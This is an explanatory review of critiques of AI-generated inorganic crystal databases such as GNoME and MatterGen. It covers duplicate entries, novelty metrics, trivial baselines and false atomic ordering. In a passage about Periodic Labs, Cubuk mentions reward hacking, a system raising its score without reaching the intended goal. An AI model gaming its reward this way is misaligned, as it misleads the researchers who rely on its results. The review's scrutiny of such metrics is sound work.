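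A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group. Cheetham and Seshadri write that chemists rarely find an entirely new structure type, which they connect with Linus Pauling's rule that crystals consist of a small number of recurring units. If so, ten compounds recently discovered by human chemists might also have produced ten matches. The result would then be weak evidence that GNoME's entries are less original than ordinary discoveries.

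The judges also knew which entries came from GNoME, and they had some freedom to decide what counted as a match. They allowed for different elements, higher symmetry and relabelled axes. Each of these allowances is reasonable, and the paper explains several matches well enough for another chemist to check them. A stronger study would fix the rules in advance, mix GNoME's entries with recent experimental discoveries, and hide each entry's origin from the judges.

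A compound can also have a known structure type but a new composition, so the ten matches do not show that anyone had made those ten compounds. Most of the counterparts the paper discusses contain different elements. Finding out how many entries describe substances already on record requires comparing compositions as well as structures, on a much larger scale.

The critics also say that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds" in either collection, but the list could still contain many. Finding none in ten random entries is compatible with up to 26% of the list being strikingly novel. Even if the 250 Explorer entries were a random sample of the stable list, which they are not, finding none among them would still allow up to 1.2%, or about 4,600 compounds. Those would be valuable discoveries if someone could pick them out. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some,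 but they point out that nobody can check almost 400,000 entries by hand. At an hour per entry, the work would take one chemist about 190 years.

### What the critics granted, and the replies

Cheetham and Seshadri write that the method produces credible overall compositions, which gives them confidence that the approach is sound. They welcome a larger stock of compounds because most breakthroughs have come from exploring compounds that were already known. They want the next version to include more chemistry. It could account for the similar behaviour of the rare earths and yttrium, and of zirconium and hafnium, and use existing crystallographic software to detect hidden symmetry. They also ask for a more organised list, with all the oxides together, for example, so that experimenters can find what they need.

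In an interview with 404 Media, Cheetham said the general methodology "probably works quite well" but needed to focus on specific needs. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, questioned the value of finding more compounds. She said chemists already had about 50,000 distinct crystalline inorganic compounds and knew the properties of only a fraction of them.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media it stood by all the claims in the GNoME paper. It said the work had produced "orders of magnitude more candidate materials" than science had known, and that outside scientists had independently made hundreds of them. It also said that finding new compounds with known structures but different elements was part of the design.

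This last reply fairly answers the complaint about the arsenate, since much of the search worked by substitution in known structures. It doesn't address the alloys whose rare earths would mix, or the actinium compounds. The word "candidate" is also more cautious than the paper's abstract. Most of the 736 independently made compounds reported as matches were older than the project.

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the materials team at DeepMind, came closer to the critics' view of the physics in a September 2024 podcast interview, Latitude Media's *Can AI revolutionize materials discovery?* He said GNoME was mainly a test of whether machine learning could find materials that are stable at absolute zero. Predicting stability at room conditions was one of the team's next goals, he said, but it was still well beyond the field, and entropy made it much harder. Asked what AI had discovered so far that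 people would have missed or found much more slowly, he answered, "I think not a whole lot." An editor's note in an accompanying article, Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* (2024), clarifies that the 2.2 million materials are theoretical and that the 380,000 are stable at zero kelvin.

Others at DeepMind continued to present the count much as before. In slides from October 2024, Aykol (2024), another GNoME author, credited it with the "computational discovery of >400k new stable materials". In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads DeepMind's science programme, repeated the figures of 2.2 million new materials and 800 years of progress. Kohli added that the most promising candidates still need synthesis and testing.

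Cubuk's start-up, Periodic Labs, runs its own laboratory. In Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* (2025), the host asked him how the company would reward its AI in the search for better superconductors. Cubuk was undecided, but he said reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving the intended goal, "can be a problem even in DFT". He preferred to reward a measured increase in the temperature at which a material superconducts, because a physical measurement would be much harder for a system to manipulate.

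## Checking entries for duplicates and earlier records

Cheetham and Seshadri checked ten random entries against the literature by hand. A computer can check the whole list, but someone first has to choose a matching criterion, a reference set and a baseline. The baseline is a simple method, such as putting random elements into known arrangements, and its score shows how much novelty can be produced without skill. Depending on these choices, the same 500 crystals can look almost all new or almost all known.

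### Repeats inside the list

The simplest check compares the entries only with each other. Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues ran it on GNoME's list. They found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, 43 triplets and one quadruplet, according to Chawla's report for Chemical & Engineering News, *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025).

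These figures probably overlap. Kurlin's summary, *Ultra fast duplicate detection*, lists 1,089 pairs, 43 triples and one set of four. Each triple contains three pairs and the set of four contains six, which gives 1,089 + 129 + 6 = 1,224 pairs. Keeping one entry from each group would remove 1,089 + 86 + 3 = 1,178 entries, or 0.3% of the 384,870. Established databases also contain duplicates. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025), which merges several computed collections, used a different test and found about 4,700 in the Materials Project.

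The exact duplicates barely change the total, but they suggest that nobody ran a basic check before release. *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) describes more than 1,000 pairs of identical files listed as different entries. Daniel Widdowson, Kurlin's doctoral student, told Chawla that replacing atoms could explain near-duplicates but hardly exact ones, because the simulation should have moved the new atoms to slightly different positions.

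The Liverpool group also found that more than 10% of the stable structures, or over 38,000 entries, may be near-duplicates of existing crystals. Their method compares the positions of atoms but not their elements, and Kurlin says that a near-duplicate may have an atom or two replaced. Two near-duplicates can therefore be different compounds, like the arsenate and the phosphate that Cheetham and Seshadri compared. Whether the second one deserves credit depends on how valuable the substitution is, which a geometric comparison cannot determine.

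By December 2025, critics were calling for the retraction of the GNoME paper, which had about 1,000 citations, because many of the crystals it presented as novel were duplicates. The exact repeats are too few to justify a retraction. The near-duplicates are a better reason to correct the claims of novelty, but removing them would still leave almost nine-tenths of the list.

Ignoring the elements does help to catch copied data. In *Duplicate dilemma: resolved in 2022* (2026), Kurlin describes pairs of entries in the Cambridge Structural Database, the main archive for crystals of organic molecules, whose coordinates agree almost to the last decimal place although one metal replaces another. Five journals opened investigations into the first five pairs, and two papers have since been retracted. In an earlier article also titled *Duplicate dilemma*, the database's curators, Johnson, Bruno and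 colleagues, doubt that large numbers of duplicates are entering the archives. They give the example of ROY, a compound with more than 90 recorded structure determinations. Repeated measurements of one crystal are worth keeping in an archive of measurements, but not in a list of discoveries.

### When two structures count as the same

StructureMatcher's tolerance is a fraction of the typical spacing between atoms, which the program calculates as the cube root of the volume per atom. For table salt, this spacing is about 2.8 ångströms. *CrystalReasoner* sets the fraction at 0.3, so an atom in a crystal with this spacing could be 0.84 ångströms out of place and still match.

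Any such tolerance can give inconsistent answers. Suppose that structures A, B and C have a large unit cell and differ only in the position of one atom. In B the atom is 0.6 ångströms from its position in A, and in C it is 0.6 ångströms further in the same direction. With a tolerance of 0.84, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. *CrystalReasoner* counts unique structures by going through a batch in order and keeping each one that matches nothing it has already kept. It therefore counts two structures (A and C) if A comes first, but only one if B comes first.

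Kurlin goes further, arguing that a long enough chain of small shifts can connect any two crystals. If crystals one small shift apart count as the same, and so do all crystals along a chain, then every crystal is the same as every other. He compares this to the old puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes the grains one by one.

Another problem is that a tiny shift in atoms can make a crystal's unit cell much larger. Salt's smallest cell has two atoms. If one atom in every block of 64 moves slightly, the smallest repeating unit grows to all 64 atoms, although the crystal has hardly changed. A program can ignore shifts below a certain size, but this introduces another cutoff.

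Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, avoid cells by describing each atom through its distances to its neighbours. Their method works as follows:

1. For each atom in the repeating unit, list the distances to its 100 nearest neighbours, in increasing order. In salt, every list starts with six distances of 2.8 ångströms and twelve of 4.0, however one draws the cell.
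2. Subtract from the *k*-th distance the value expected from the crystal's density alone, which grows with the cube root of *k*. For salt, the first distance becomes about +1.06 and the sixth about −0.36.
3. Pair the lists of one crystal with those of another in the way that gives the lowest average difference, where the difference between two lists is the largest gap between corresponding numbers.
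4. Repeat this for every crystal in the reference set and take the smallest result.

In symbols, the local novelty distance of a crystal *S* from a reference set *D* is

$$\mathrm{LND}(S;D)=\min_{Q\in D}\ \mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{PDA}(S),\mathrm{PDA}(Q)\big)$$

where PDA is the table of adjusted distances from step 2 and EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the result of step 3. If every atom moves by at most ε, and ε is less than half the shortest distance between atoms, the result changes by at most 2ε. A novelty distance of 0.2 ångströms therefore means that at least one atom would have to move by 0.1 ångströms or more to turn the crystal into its nearest known neighbour.

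*New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the calculation took about 35 minutes for 170,513 ordered ICSD structures on an ordinary desktop computer. The A-Lab had reported making 43 materials, and Widdowson and Kurlin used the method to find near-duplicates of them in ICSD and the Materials Project.

A distance is more informative than a yes or no, because each reader can apply a different cutoff. But counting discoveries still requires some cutoff, which brings back the problem of chains. The method also doesn't determine whether a change of element matters. Shared arrangements are common even in standard data. *Framework-Conditional Open Materials Generation* (2026) compared structures regardless of their elements in MP-20, a widely used set of 45,231 crystals from the Materials Project, and found that about 18% were exact duplicates in their arrangement of atoms.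 This figure is not directly comparable with GNoME's figure of over 10%, because the two measures differ.

### What simple methods score

A novelty rate of 95% is unimpressive when a program that uses only a few rules of chemistry gets 98%. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) tested four generators against two simple methods.

Random enumeration picks one of 1,783 known structure types, assigns random elements to its sites and keeps the result if the elements' usual charges can balance. For example, manganese, iron and sulfur can be assigned to the sites of the spinel structure type in six ways, but only Mn₂FeS₄ and Fe₂MnS₄ pass. Ion exchange replaces one or more ions in a stable Materials Project compound, much as GNoME's structural pipeline did. It can turn CaTiO₃ into SrTiO₃ or SrZrS₃. Neither method can produce a new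 structure type.

Szymanski and Bartel ran each method until it had produced 500 structures that matched nothing in the Materials Project, and then calculated their stability with DFT. They counted a structure as stable only if it was on or below the hull. The last column is the product of their novelty and stability rates, ignoring repeats.

| Method | New to the Materials Project | Stable, among the new ones | New structure type, among the new ones | New and stable per 1,000 generated |
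|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random enumeration | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 14 |
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 0% | 67 |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 24 |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 17 |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 8 |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 28 |

Random enumeration has the highest novelty rate because most random combinations of elements are in no database, usually because they are unstable. A developer credited only for novelty would do best to use it. Ion exchange clearly produces the largest number of stable crystals, 46 out of 500. Random enumeration produces 7 and the four generators produce 9 to 15, and some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

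The generators did better in two other respects. When Szymanski and Bartel first filtered the candidates with a fast energy model, the stability rate rose to 22.4% for FTCP and 17.0% for CrystaLLM, against 15.2% for ion exchange. The generators also proposed new structure types, which neither baseline can do. None of these roughly 91 proposals was stable, but with so few, the true rate could still be as high as 3.2%, which is no worse than the generators' overall rates. However, most of them were more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.

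Research on drug-like molecules had already shown that a program can score well on novelty without learning any chemistry. *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz et al., 2019) introduced AddCarbon, which inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. The result usually counts as novel because it is missing from the training data. For crystals, replacing lanthanum with actinium would be an equally easy change. A generator's novelty rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the rate for a trivial method, using the same matching criterion and reference set.

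### How the reference set changes the answer

*CrystalReasoner*, a language model that writes crystal structures on request, shows how much a novelty count depends on the reference set. Its main result is that 3.68% of its structures, about 377 of 10,240, are stable, unique and novel. The novelty test compares these structures only with the Materials Project entries used to fine-tune the model. The requested formulas came from other Materials Project entries held back for testing, so the model could reproduce a known crystal exactly and still have it counted as novel. A structure could fail the novelty test only if the requested formula matched that of a training entry, which was true of just 21.5% of requests.

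The developers also checked novelty against the combined Materials Project and Alexandria data, but loosened the stability threshold from zero to 0.1 eV per atom at the same time. This gave 1.37%, a fall of less than two-thirds. With the threshold back at zero, only 17 structures remain, or 0.17%, so changing the reference set alone removed about 95% of the successes. The two competing models kept nine and two structures, and *CrystalReasoner* acknowledges that these numbers are too small to rank the three.

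Song, Pang and Cheng carried out the broadest check so far in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (October 2026). They combined 55 databases into MateriaViva, a collection of 14,590,485 distinct crystals. A single database leaves out many crystals. Of the 5.9 million from Alexandria, 75.4% appear in none of the other databases. Records also overlap heavily. CaMg₂Sb₂, for example, has 21 entries across 17 databases.

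Song and colleagues then compared nine sets of proposed crystals with this collection: GNoME's, three from MatterGen, and samples of 500 from Szymanski and Bartel's other five methods. They applied four criteria, from strict to permissive:

| What has to agree | Example of a match |
|---|---|
| The structural fingerprint, a code computed from the crystal's structure | Table salt described by two different cells |
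| The formula and the space group | Two forms of one compound with the same symmetry |
| The formula alone | Table salt and its high-pressure form |
| The pattern of the formula and the space group | Table salt and magnesium oxide |

The more permissive the criterion for a match, the harder it is for a crystal to count as new. The shares that count as new for three of the sets are:

| Criterion and reference set | GNoME | Random enumeration | CrystaLLM |
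|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, Materials Project only | at least 97.9% | at least 97.9% | at least 97.9% |
| Fingerprint, all 55 databases | 96.7% | 89.4% | 70.8% |
| Formula, all 55 databases | 91.0% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| None of the four criteria, all 55 databases | 45.0% | at most 8.2% | at most 0.2% |

In each of the nine sets, between 97.9% and 100% of the structures were new by fingerprint when compared with the Materials Project alone. Song and colleagues reasonably conclude that this test cannot be used to distinguish a generator from random enumeration. But the high rates were probably due in part to how the samples were selected. Szymanski and Bartel had kept only structures that were absent from the Materials Project, so their samples would look new against it whichever method had produced them. Before this selection, FTCP's novelty rate was 38.2%.

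Under the strictest test of novelty, the share of structures that don't count as new ranges from 55% to 100% across the sets. GNoME has the lowest share. About 9% of its structures have a formula already on record, and another 46% have a new formula but the same formula pattern and space group as a known crystal. The remaining 45% match no earlier record in either way.

These shares do not measure how many of GNoME's structure types are new, because the last criterion can be wrong in either direction. Song and colleagues point out that it can match crystals with different arrangements. For example, any two P1 crystals with the same formula pattern match, wherever their atoms sit within the cell, and P1 is one of the most common space groups in GNoME's list. The criterion can also miss a known arrangement. Cheetham and Seshadri connected Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ with Zr₄Ir₂N, but the criterion would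 not match them because they differ in both formula pattern and space group.

GNoME's share of unrecorded formulas, 91%, is also high in large part because its crystals contain many elements. Four- and five-element compounds make up 87.4% of its set but 29.2% of MateriaViva. Eighty elements can form about 82,000 sets of three, 1.6 million sets of four and 24 million sets of five. Even 14.6 million crystals could not include one for every set of five, let alone for every ratio of the elements in each set. Adding another element is therefore an easy way to produce an unrecorded formula.

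CrystaLLM needs a formula as its input, and Szymanski and Bartel supplied the formulas by random enumeration. Only one of its 500 structures (0.2%) has a formula that is not already in the databases. Song and colleagues conclude from this that CrystaLLM largely reproduces recorded compositions, but the 0.2% describes the formulas it was given and is not evidence that the model copies. For the sets whose generators choose their own formulas, the shares with an unrecorded formula were 60.0% for CDVAE, 34.0% for one MatterGen run and 3.0% for FTCP.

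A match in MateriaViva usually means that someone has calculated the crystal before, not that anyone has made it. Only 357,127 of its structures, about 2.4%, come from experimental databases. Repeating a calculation earns no credit for discovery, but an earlier calculation is a much weaker objection to a claim than a decades-old experimental paper reporting the substance. Anyone judging who was first also has to check dates, because a matching record may be more recent than the claim.

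The fingerprint can treat distinct structures as duplicates. Song and colleagues found that it would merge 126,578 distinct frameworks of zeolites, which are porous minerals, into 281, so they added another identifier for such collections. The fingerprint can also miss duplicates. Among the 100 database crystals with the highest predicted stiffness, other matching methods linked at least 31 to entries that the fingerprint had treated as different. The same check found at most one in random samples of 100, so this error seems rare across the database but common among the crystals that a search for extreme properties would select.

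Disordered crystals are a larger gap, because the fingerprint cannot handle sites shared by several elements. When Song and colleagues also compared formulas with those of disordered entries, the results for the nine sets changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the number of the A-Lab's 58 targets with an unrecorded formula fell from 57 to 36. This comparison only matches formulas with the same proportions of elements, so it would miss a known mixture recorded at a slightly different ratio.

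### When distance from known crystals is the aim

One might object that a search for new materials should move away from the existing record. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. The researchers placed 167,500 ICSD entries on a map of structural similarity, divided the map into communities of similar crystals and traced how each community grew over time.

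Experimental chemists mostly report compounds similar to known ones. Of 16,582 newly reported formulas, 82.9% fell into an existing community. The share of entries that started a new community fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s. These communities are broader than structure types, and the ten largest contain crystals from 44 space groups on average. Lowering a crystal's symmetry by putting similar elements on separate sites would therefore usually leave it in the same community.

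Nguyen and colleagues then built the map from entries up to 2010 and tested where other crystals fell. A crystal counted as inside a community if it lay within the distance from the centre that contained 95% of the existing members. Of the real crystals that experimenters reported later, 60.6% were inside, compared with 36.4% of a GNoME sample and 35.8% of the Materials Project's purely theoretical entries. MatterGen's crystals were closer to the experimental record than GNoME's, and Alexandria's were further away. GNoME therefore departs from the record much as older computational searches do, so the departure is not peculiar to AI. A crystal outside the communities is not necessarily unrealistic, since almost 40% of the real crystals reported later were also outside.

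The GNoME sample of 5,000 published structures may not be typical. Nguyen and colleagues note that GNoME's developers did not fully explain how they chose these structures. None of them has the same formula as any ICSD entry since 1980, whereas thousands of ICSD records have the same formula as a structure on GNoME's full list.

Nguyen and colleagues say that the gap between computed and experimental crystals is "not a defect in either side". Experimenters stay near known compounds partly because these offer starting points for synthesis, while a computational search can deliberately go elsewhere. Whether going elsewhere is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the best material for a job may not need a new one. In Song and colleagues' search for stiff crystals, screening known structures reached a higher verified value than generating new ones.

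This is a good reason not to treat distance from known materials as a fault, but it does not justify rewarding distance alone. Random enumeration also produces formulas that chemists have never reported, and almost all of the resulting crystals are unstable. The argument also does not justify repeats, which add nothing to any search.

There is only limited evidence that closeness to known crystals makes a compound easier to produce. Nguyen and colleagues scored 42 of the A-Lab's targets and found that those labelled as made were, on average, closer to the experimental record than those with inconclusive results. They also compared their scores with a collection of published syntheses, using maps that ended in three different years. Crystals in the closest tenth were 1.08 to 1.40 times as likely to appear in the collection as those in the most distant tenth, and only the highest ratio was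 statistically significant. They propose a direct test in which a laboratory tries to make crystals from every distance band and records how often it succeeds.

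## Recognising known disordered compounds presented as new ordered ones

An ordered version of a known disordered crystal can pass a duplicate check. An example is Na₂ClBr, an ordered version of the mixed salt of sodium chloride and sodium bromide. One disordered compound can produce a very large number of such entries.

### How one compound becomes many entries

The cubic cell of the mixed salt has four sites that can hold chlorine or bromine. Not counting rotations and shifts, there is only one way to fill two with chlorine and two with bromine, which gives the layered Na₂ClBr. A block of eight cells has 32 such sites and about 601 million ways to put bromine on half of them. The block has 1,536 symmetry operations, so these arrangements include at least 391,000 different crystals, all of which a chemist would call the same mixed salt.

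GNoME's structural pipeline avoided this version of the problem by running DFT on only one structure per formula. But similar elements can be mixed in many proportions, and each proportion gives a different formula. Suppose a known compound has 12 rare-earth sites in its cell. There are 455 ways to choose three elements from yttrium and the lanthanides other than promethium, and 55 ways to divide the 12 sites among each set of three, which makes about 25,000 formulas from one compound.

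Some of these would fail the stability test, but it is easy to pass here because any energy advantage over the competing compounds is enough. When the elements are nearly interchangeable, that advantage may be only a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt per atom.

### Why heat removes the order

At a given temperature, a crystal tends towards the state with the lowest free energy, *F* = *E* − *TS*. Here *E* is the energy, *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy, which increases with the number of arrangements open to the atoms. If two elements share *N* sites equally, there are roughly 2 to the power of *N* arrangements. The resulting configurational entropy is

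$$S = k\ln W \approx k\ln 2^N = Nk\ln 2$$

where *W* is the number of arrangements and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Each mixed site therefore contributes *k* ln 2, or about 0.00006 eV per kelvin. At absolute zero the term *TS* vanishes, so the calculation prefers an ordered arrangement however small its advantage.

Suppose that the ordered crystal's energy is lower by Δ*E* per atom than that of the random mixture, and that a fraction *f* of all the atoms can mix. The two states have equal free energy at

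$$T = \frac{\Delta E}{f\,k\ln 2}$$

Above this temperature the mixture wins. If a third of the atoms can mix, the results are:

| Energy advantage of the ordered crystal | Temperature at which it loses |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 eV per atom | about 5 K |
| 0.006 eV per atom | about 300 K, or room temperature |
| 0.036 eV per atom | about 1,800 K |

This idealised estimate assumes equal amounts of two elements and completely random mixing, and it ignores vibrations. In real mixtures, some pairs of neighbouring atoms are often more common than random mixing would produce, which lowers the entropy. Unequal amounts also lower it, though only slightly at a ratio of one to two. Crystals can be disordered in other ways too. Antypov, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish seven types of disordered site in *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials* and propose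 changes to the usual entropy calculation.

These corrections could move the 300 K threshold noticeably, but they would not make an ordering that disappears at 5 K plausible. Atoms in a solid that cold can hardly change places, so a crystal that was disordered when it formed would stay disordered.

### A test of GNoME's orderings

Song, Law and Cheng (2026) calculated the energies of 0.0001 and 0.036 eV per atom in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*. They had AI agents search for simple numerical limits that real crystals satisfy and deliberately damaged ones do not. Eight limits remained after about two million evaluations.

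One of the eight concerns site simplicity. Two sites are equivalent if a symmetry operation of the crystal carries one onto the other. The law states that the number of inequivalent sites should be at most two-thirds of all the sites in the unit cell:

$$\frac{n_{\text{inequivalent sites}}}{n_{\text{sites}}} \le \frac{2}{3}$$

The limit is numerical and is related to Pauling's rule that a crystal contains few kinds of site. It is only a statistical regularity, since about one in twelve of the experimental structures used to set the limit exceeds it.

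In a random sample of 5,000 GNoME structures, 40.6% exceeded the limit. These included every structure in space group P1 (where no two atoms in the smallest cell are equivalent) and nearly all those in Pm and Cm.

The result depends partly on which cell one uses. Table salt has two inequivalent sites out of eight in its cubic cell, which is within the limit, but its smallest cell exceeds the limit with two out of two. The usual cell for Cm holds two copies of every atom, so its fraction can never exceed one-half. Since nearly all the Cm entries failed, Song, Law and Cheng must have used smaller cells for them. If they used larger cells for the experimental structures, part of the difference would be an artefact. This problem is less likely to affect a comparison within the Materials Project, because both groups come from the same database. There, 84% to 89% of the crystals with an experimental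 record met the limit, against 43% to 66% of those without one.

Song, Law and Cheng then tested two possible causes of the low symmetry of GNoME's structures. One was that the atoms had not settled into their best positions. That explanation is unlikely, because relaxing 150 entries further released a median of less than 0.001 eV per atom.

The other possible cause was artificial order. The team sampled 150 entries that exceeded the limit, and 113 of them contained a pair of similar elements, such as two rare earths or zirconium and hafnium. Giving both elements the same label, without moving any atoms, brought 78% of the 113 within the limit and raised the symmetry of 79%. It did neither for any of the 27 experimental structures that also contained similar elements.

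If these samples are representative, roughly 24% of all GNoME's structures (0.406 × 113/150 × 0.78) exceed the limit but fall within it once similar elements share a label. Other structures could contain artificial order without exceeding the limit.

For 23 of the GNoME entries and 10 experimental structures, the team used DFT to relax every distinct arrangement of the similar elements. Scrambling the published arrangement raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 eV per atom in the GNoME entries and 0.036 eV per atom in the experimental structures. In 18 of the 23 GNoME entries, and in none of the experimental structures, the arrangements became interchangeable below 300 K.

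The exact value of 0.0001 eV means little, because it is at or below the usual precision of such calculations. But the contrast is good evidence that much of the order in GNoME's structures would not survive in a real crystal, and it shows that the method can recognise order that does survive. The 23 entries came from a group that already looked suspicious, so 18 out of 23 is not an estimate for the whole list.

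### The prediction that 80% to 84% would be disordered

Johannes Margraf's group at the University of Bayreuth and its collaborators produced a much higher estimate. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ICSD to predict from a compound's formula alone whether it will be disordered. The model predicted disorder in 80% to 84% of the entries on GNoME's list.

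Disorder is common in the experimental record. Of the 219,719 ICSD structures that the group could read, 47% are disordered. Most ordered structures contain three elements or fewer, while disordered ones most often contain four. Similar elements are especially likely to share sites, particularly the rare earths. GNoME's list consists mostly of compounds with four or five elements, so it should contain a good deal of disorder even if its search method had no other fault.

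For training, Jakob and colleagues kept only measurements at room temperature and normal pressure. They also removed crystals in which an element fills only some of its sites, which left 118,684 structures. In 35% of these, different elements share a site. They trained on 60% of the data, used 10% to choose the model's settings, and tested on the remaining 30%:

| Method | Correct on the test data |
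|---|---|
| Call every compound ordered | 65% |
| Use only the pair of elements most likely to mix | 75% |
| Average the descriptions of all the elements | 84% |
| Process the elements in sequence, weighted by their amounts | 90% |

The last method produced the GNoME estimate. The model gives each formula a probability of disorder, and 84% of GNoME's entries scored above 50%. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the share fell to 80%. At that threshold, the model wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered crystals in the test data. If the same error rate held for GNoME, at least 79% of its entries would be disordered.

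That error rate may not hold for GNoME's formulas, which differ greatly from those in ICSD. Jakob and colleagues attach "a significant degree of uncertainty" to their prediction for this reason. The test may also have been too easy, because they divided the data by structure. Many formulas have several structures, so some test formulas had probably appeared in training.

They also checked the model against earlier criticism. It flagged 16 of the 23 reported A-Lab products that have known disordered forms. It also flagged nine of the ten random GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri had examined, but this is weak evidence that the model is accurate. A model that flags 84% of a list will flag eight or nine of ten random entries on average, whether it is right or wrong. Nobody has made these ten compounds, so it is not known whether they are disordered.

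The comparison between databases is more reliable than the exact percentage. The same model flagged 39% to 47% of the Materials Project entries that have no match in ICSD, about half GNoME's share. Jakob and colleagues suggest a reason for this difference besides the number of elements. GNoME looked for formulas missing from databases that began with the ordered part of ICSD. Excluding known ordered compounds may have left a larger share of formulas that tend to form disordered structures.

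The estimate covers the 554,054 structures in GNoME's public release in February 2025, all within 0.001 eV per atom of the hull. Nature applied the estimate to the roughly 380,000 compounds in the original announcement. In the same article, Cubuk accepted that many of GNoME's ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered.

### Why another study found fewer than 1%

Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, searched for disordered counterparts already on record and found them for only 0.73% of GNoME's entries. Jakob and colleagues studied a different question, predicting whether the atoms would mix if someone made the compound.

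Their program works as follows:

1. Describe the ordered crystal by its space group, its types of site and the element on each.
2. Choose two or more of the elements, replace them all with one dummy element, and calculate the symmetry again.
3. Put the real elements back as a mixture on the shared sites.
4. Look for the resulting description among the crystals in ICSD, including the disordered ones.
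5. Repeat this for every choice of elements. A compound of four elements has 11 such choices.

The description does not fix the proportions on a shared site, so it can match a known mixture with a different ratio, which a search by formula cannot do. The program found disordered counterparts for 21 of the 35 compounds that the A-Lab reported making, including three that earlier critics had suspected but not identified. In a sample of 50,000 stable GNoME entries, it found 367 disordered counterparts.

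The figure is low mainly because the program can match an entry only to a compound already on record with the same elements. Cheetham and Seshadri connected Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ with Zr₄Ir₂N by hand, but the program would not, because Zr₄Ir₂N contains no hafnium or niobium. GNoME's search targeted unfamiliar combinations of elements, so few of its entries could have such a match. Yamazaki and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound on how many entries are prone to disorder.

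An ordered crystal that matches a known disordered compound may still be real. In ICSD, 6.1% of ordered structures also have a disordered counterpart. Some of these may come from measurements that failed to detect the disorder, but others are probably compounds that exist in both forms.

The estimates for GNoME's list therefore measure different things:

| Question | Share of entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
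| Does the formula resemble those of disordered compounds? | 80% to 84% | Jakob and colleagues |
| Does the crystal have too many inequivalent sites? | 40.6% | Song, Law and Cheng |
| Does the excess disappear when similar elements share a label? | about 24% | Estimate from the same study |
| Is a disordered version with the same elements in ICSD? | 0.73% | Yamazaki and colleagues |

The first three rows raise doubts about whether the listed crystals could exist as drawn. The last row is the starting point for estimating how many entries are known substances under another description. On this evidence, false order is probably common in GNoME's list, but few entries repeat a disordered compound already on record.

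### MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆

One of MatterGen's proposals, TaCr₂O₆, has been synthesised and then disputed. Zeni and colleagues used the model to generate crystals with a chosen bulk modulus, which measures resistance to being squeezed from all sides. They then made TaCr₂O₆ and measured a value within 20% of the target. They reported that the product was a disordered version of the predicted crystal, with tantalum and chromium sharing sites.

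The *Peer Review File* (2025) for the MatterGen paper shows that referees had raised novelty early on. One wrote that absence from the reference set was "certainly not enough" to make a material novel, and objected to the lack of any synthesis. Another asked how the method distinguished closely related compounds. Zeni and colleagues added the synthesis and further measures of novelty in revision, and the first of these referees then supported publication.

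In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026), a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued that the product was a known compound. Chemists first reported TaCrO₄ in 1971 and determined its structure in 1972. Tantalum and chromium share its metal sites at random, in the structure type of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide. Juelsholt compared the two compounds in several steps:

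1. The predicted cell of TaCr₂O₆ is three rutile cells stacked on top of each other. If the metals share sites, one cell is enough.
2. That single cell measures 4.640 by 3.036 ångströms in the new product and 4.638 by 3.018 in the old compound.
3. The oxygen atoms seem to be in different places, but only because one description is turned by 90 degrees. After rotation, their coordinates agree within the measurement error.
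4. The remaining difference is the ratio of tantalum to chromium, which is 1 to 2 in the prediction and 1 to 1 in the known compound.

Juelsholt then reanalysed the published X-ray data to find the product's actual ratio. Such an analysis adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. Zeni and colleagues' model assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible, and this assumption affects which ratio fits best. With realistic vibrations, Juelsholt obtained Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, which is nearer to the known compound than to the prediction. The sample also contained 10% chromium oxide by weight, compared with the 2% originally reported.

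The new fit is better, but the ratio is still uncertain. Juelsholt had to correct for the instrument without knowing its details, and suggests measuring the sample again. Charge balance gives some support to the new ratio. In oxides, chromium commonly has a charge of +3 and tantalum +5, which balance the oxygen exactly in TaCrO₄. TaCr₂O₆ would be one positive charge short, and a fourth referee had already noted that it would require +6 tantalum.

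The claim in Juelsholt's subtitle that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset" needs some qualification. The disordered TaCrO₄ is in the reference set for MatterGen's novelty test, and the training data contains at least three ordered versions of it, each with tantalum and chromium on separate sites. None of these has the formula TaCr₂O₆, so the model did not simply copy an entry. It generated a compound with a different ratio of tantalum to chromium, from a family already in its training data, and the novelty test accepted it. Adding disordered crystals to a reference set does not prevent this if a match still requires the same proportions of elements.

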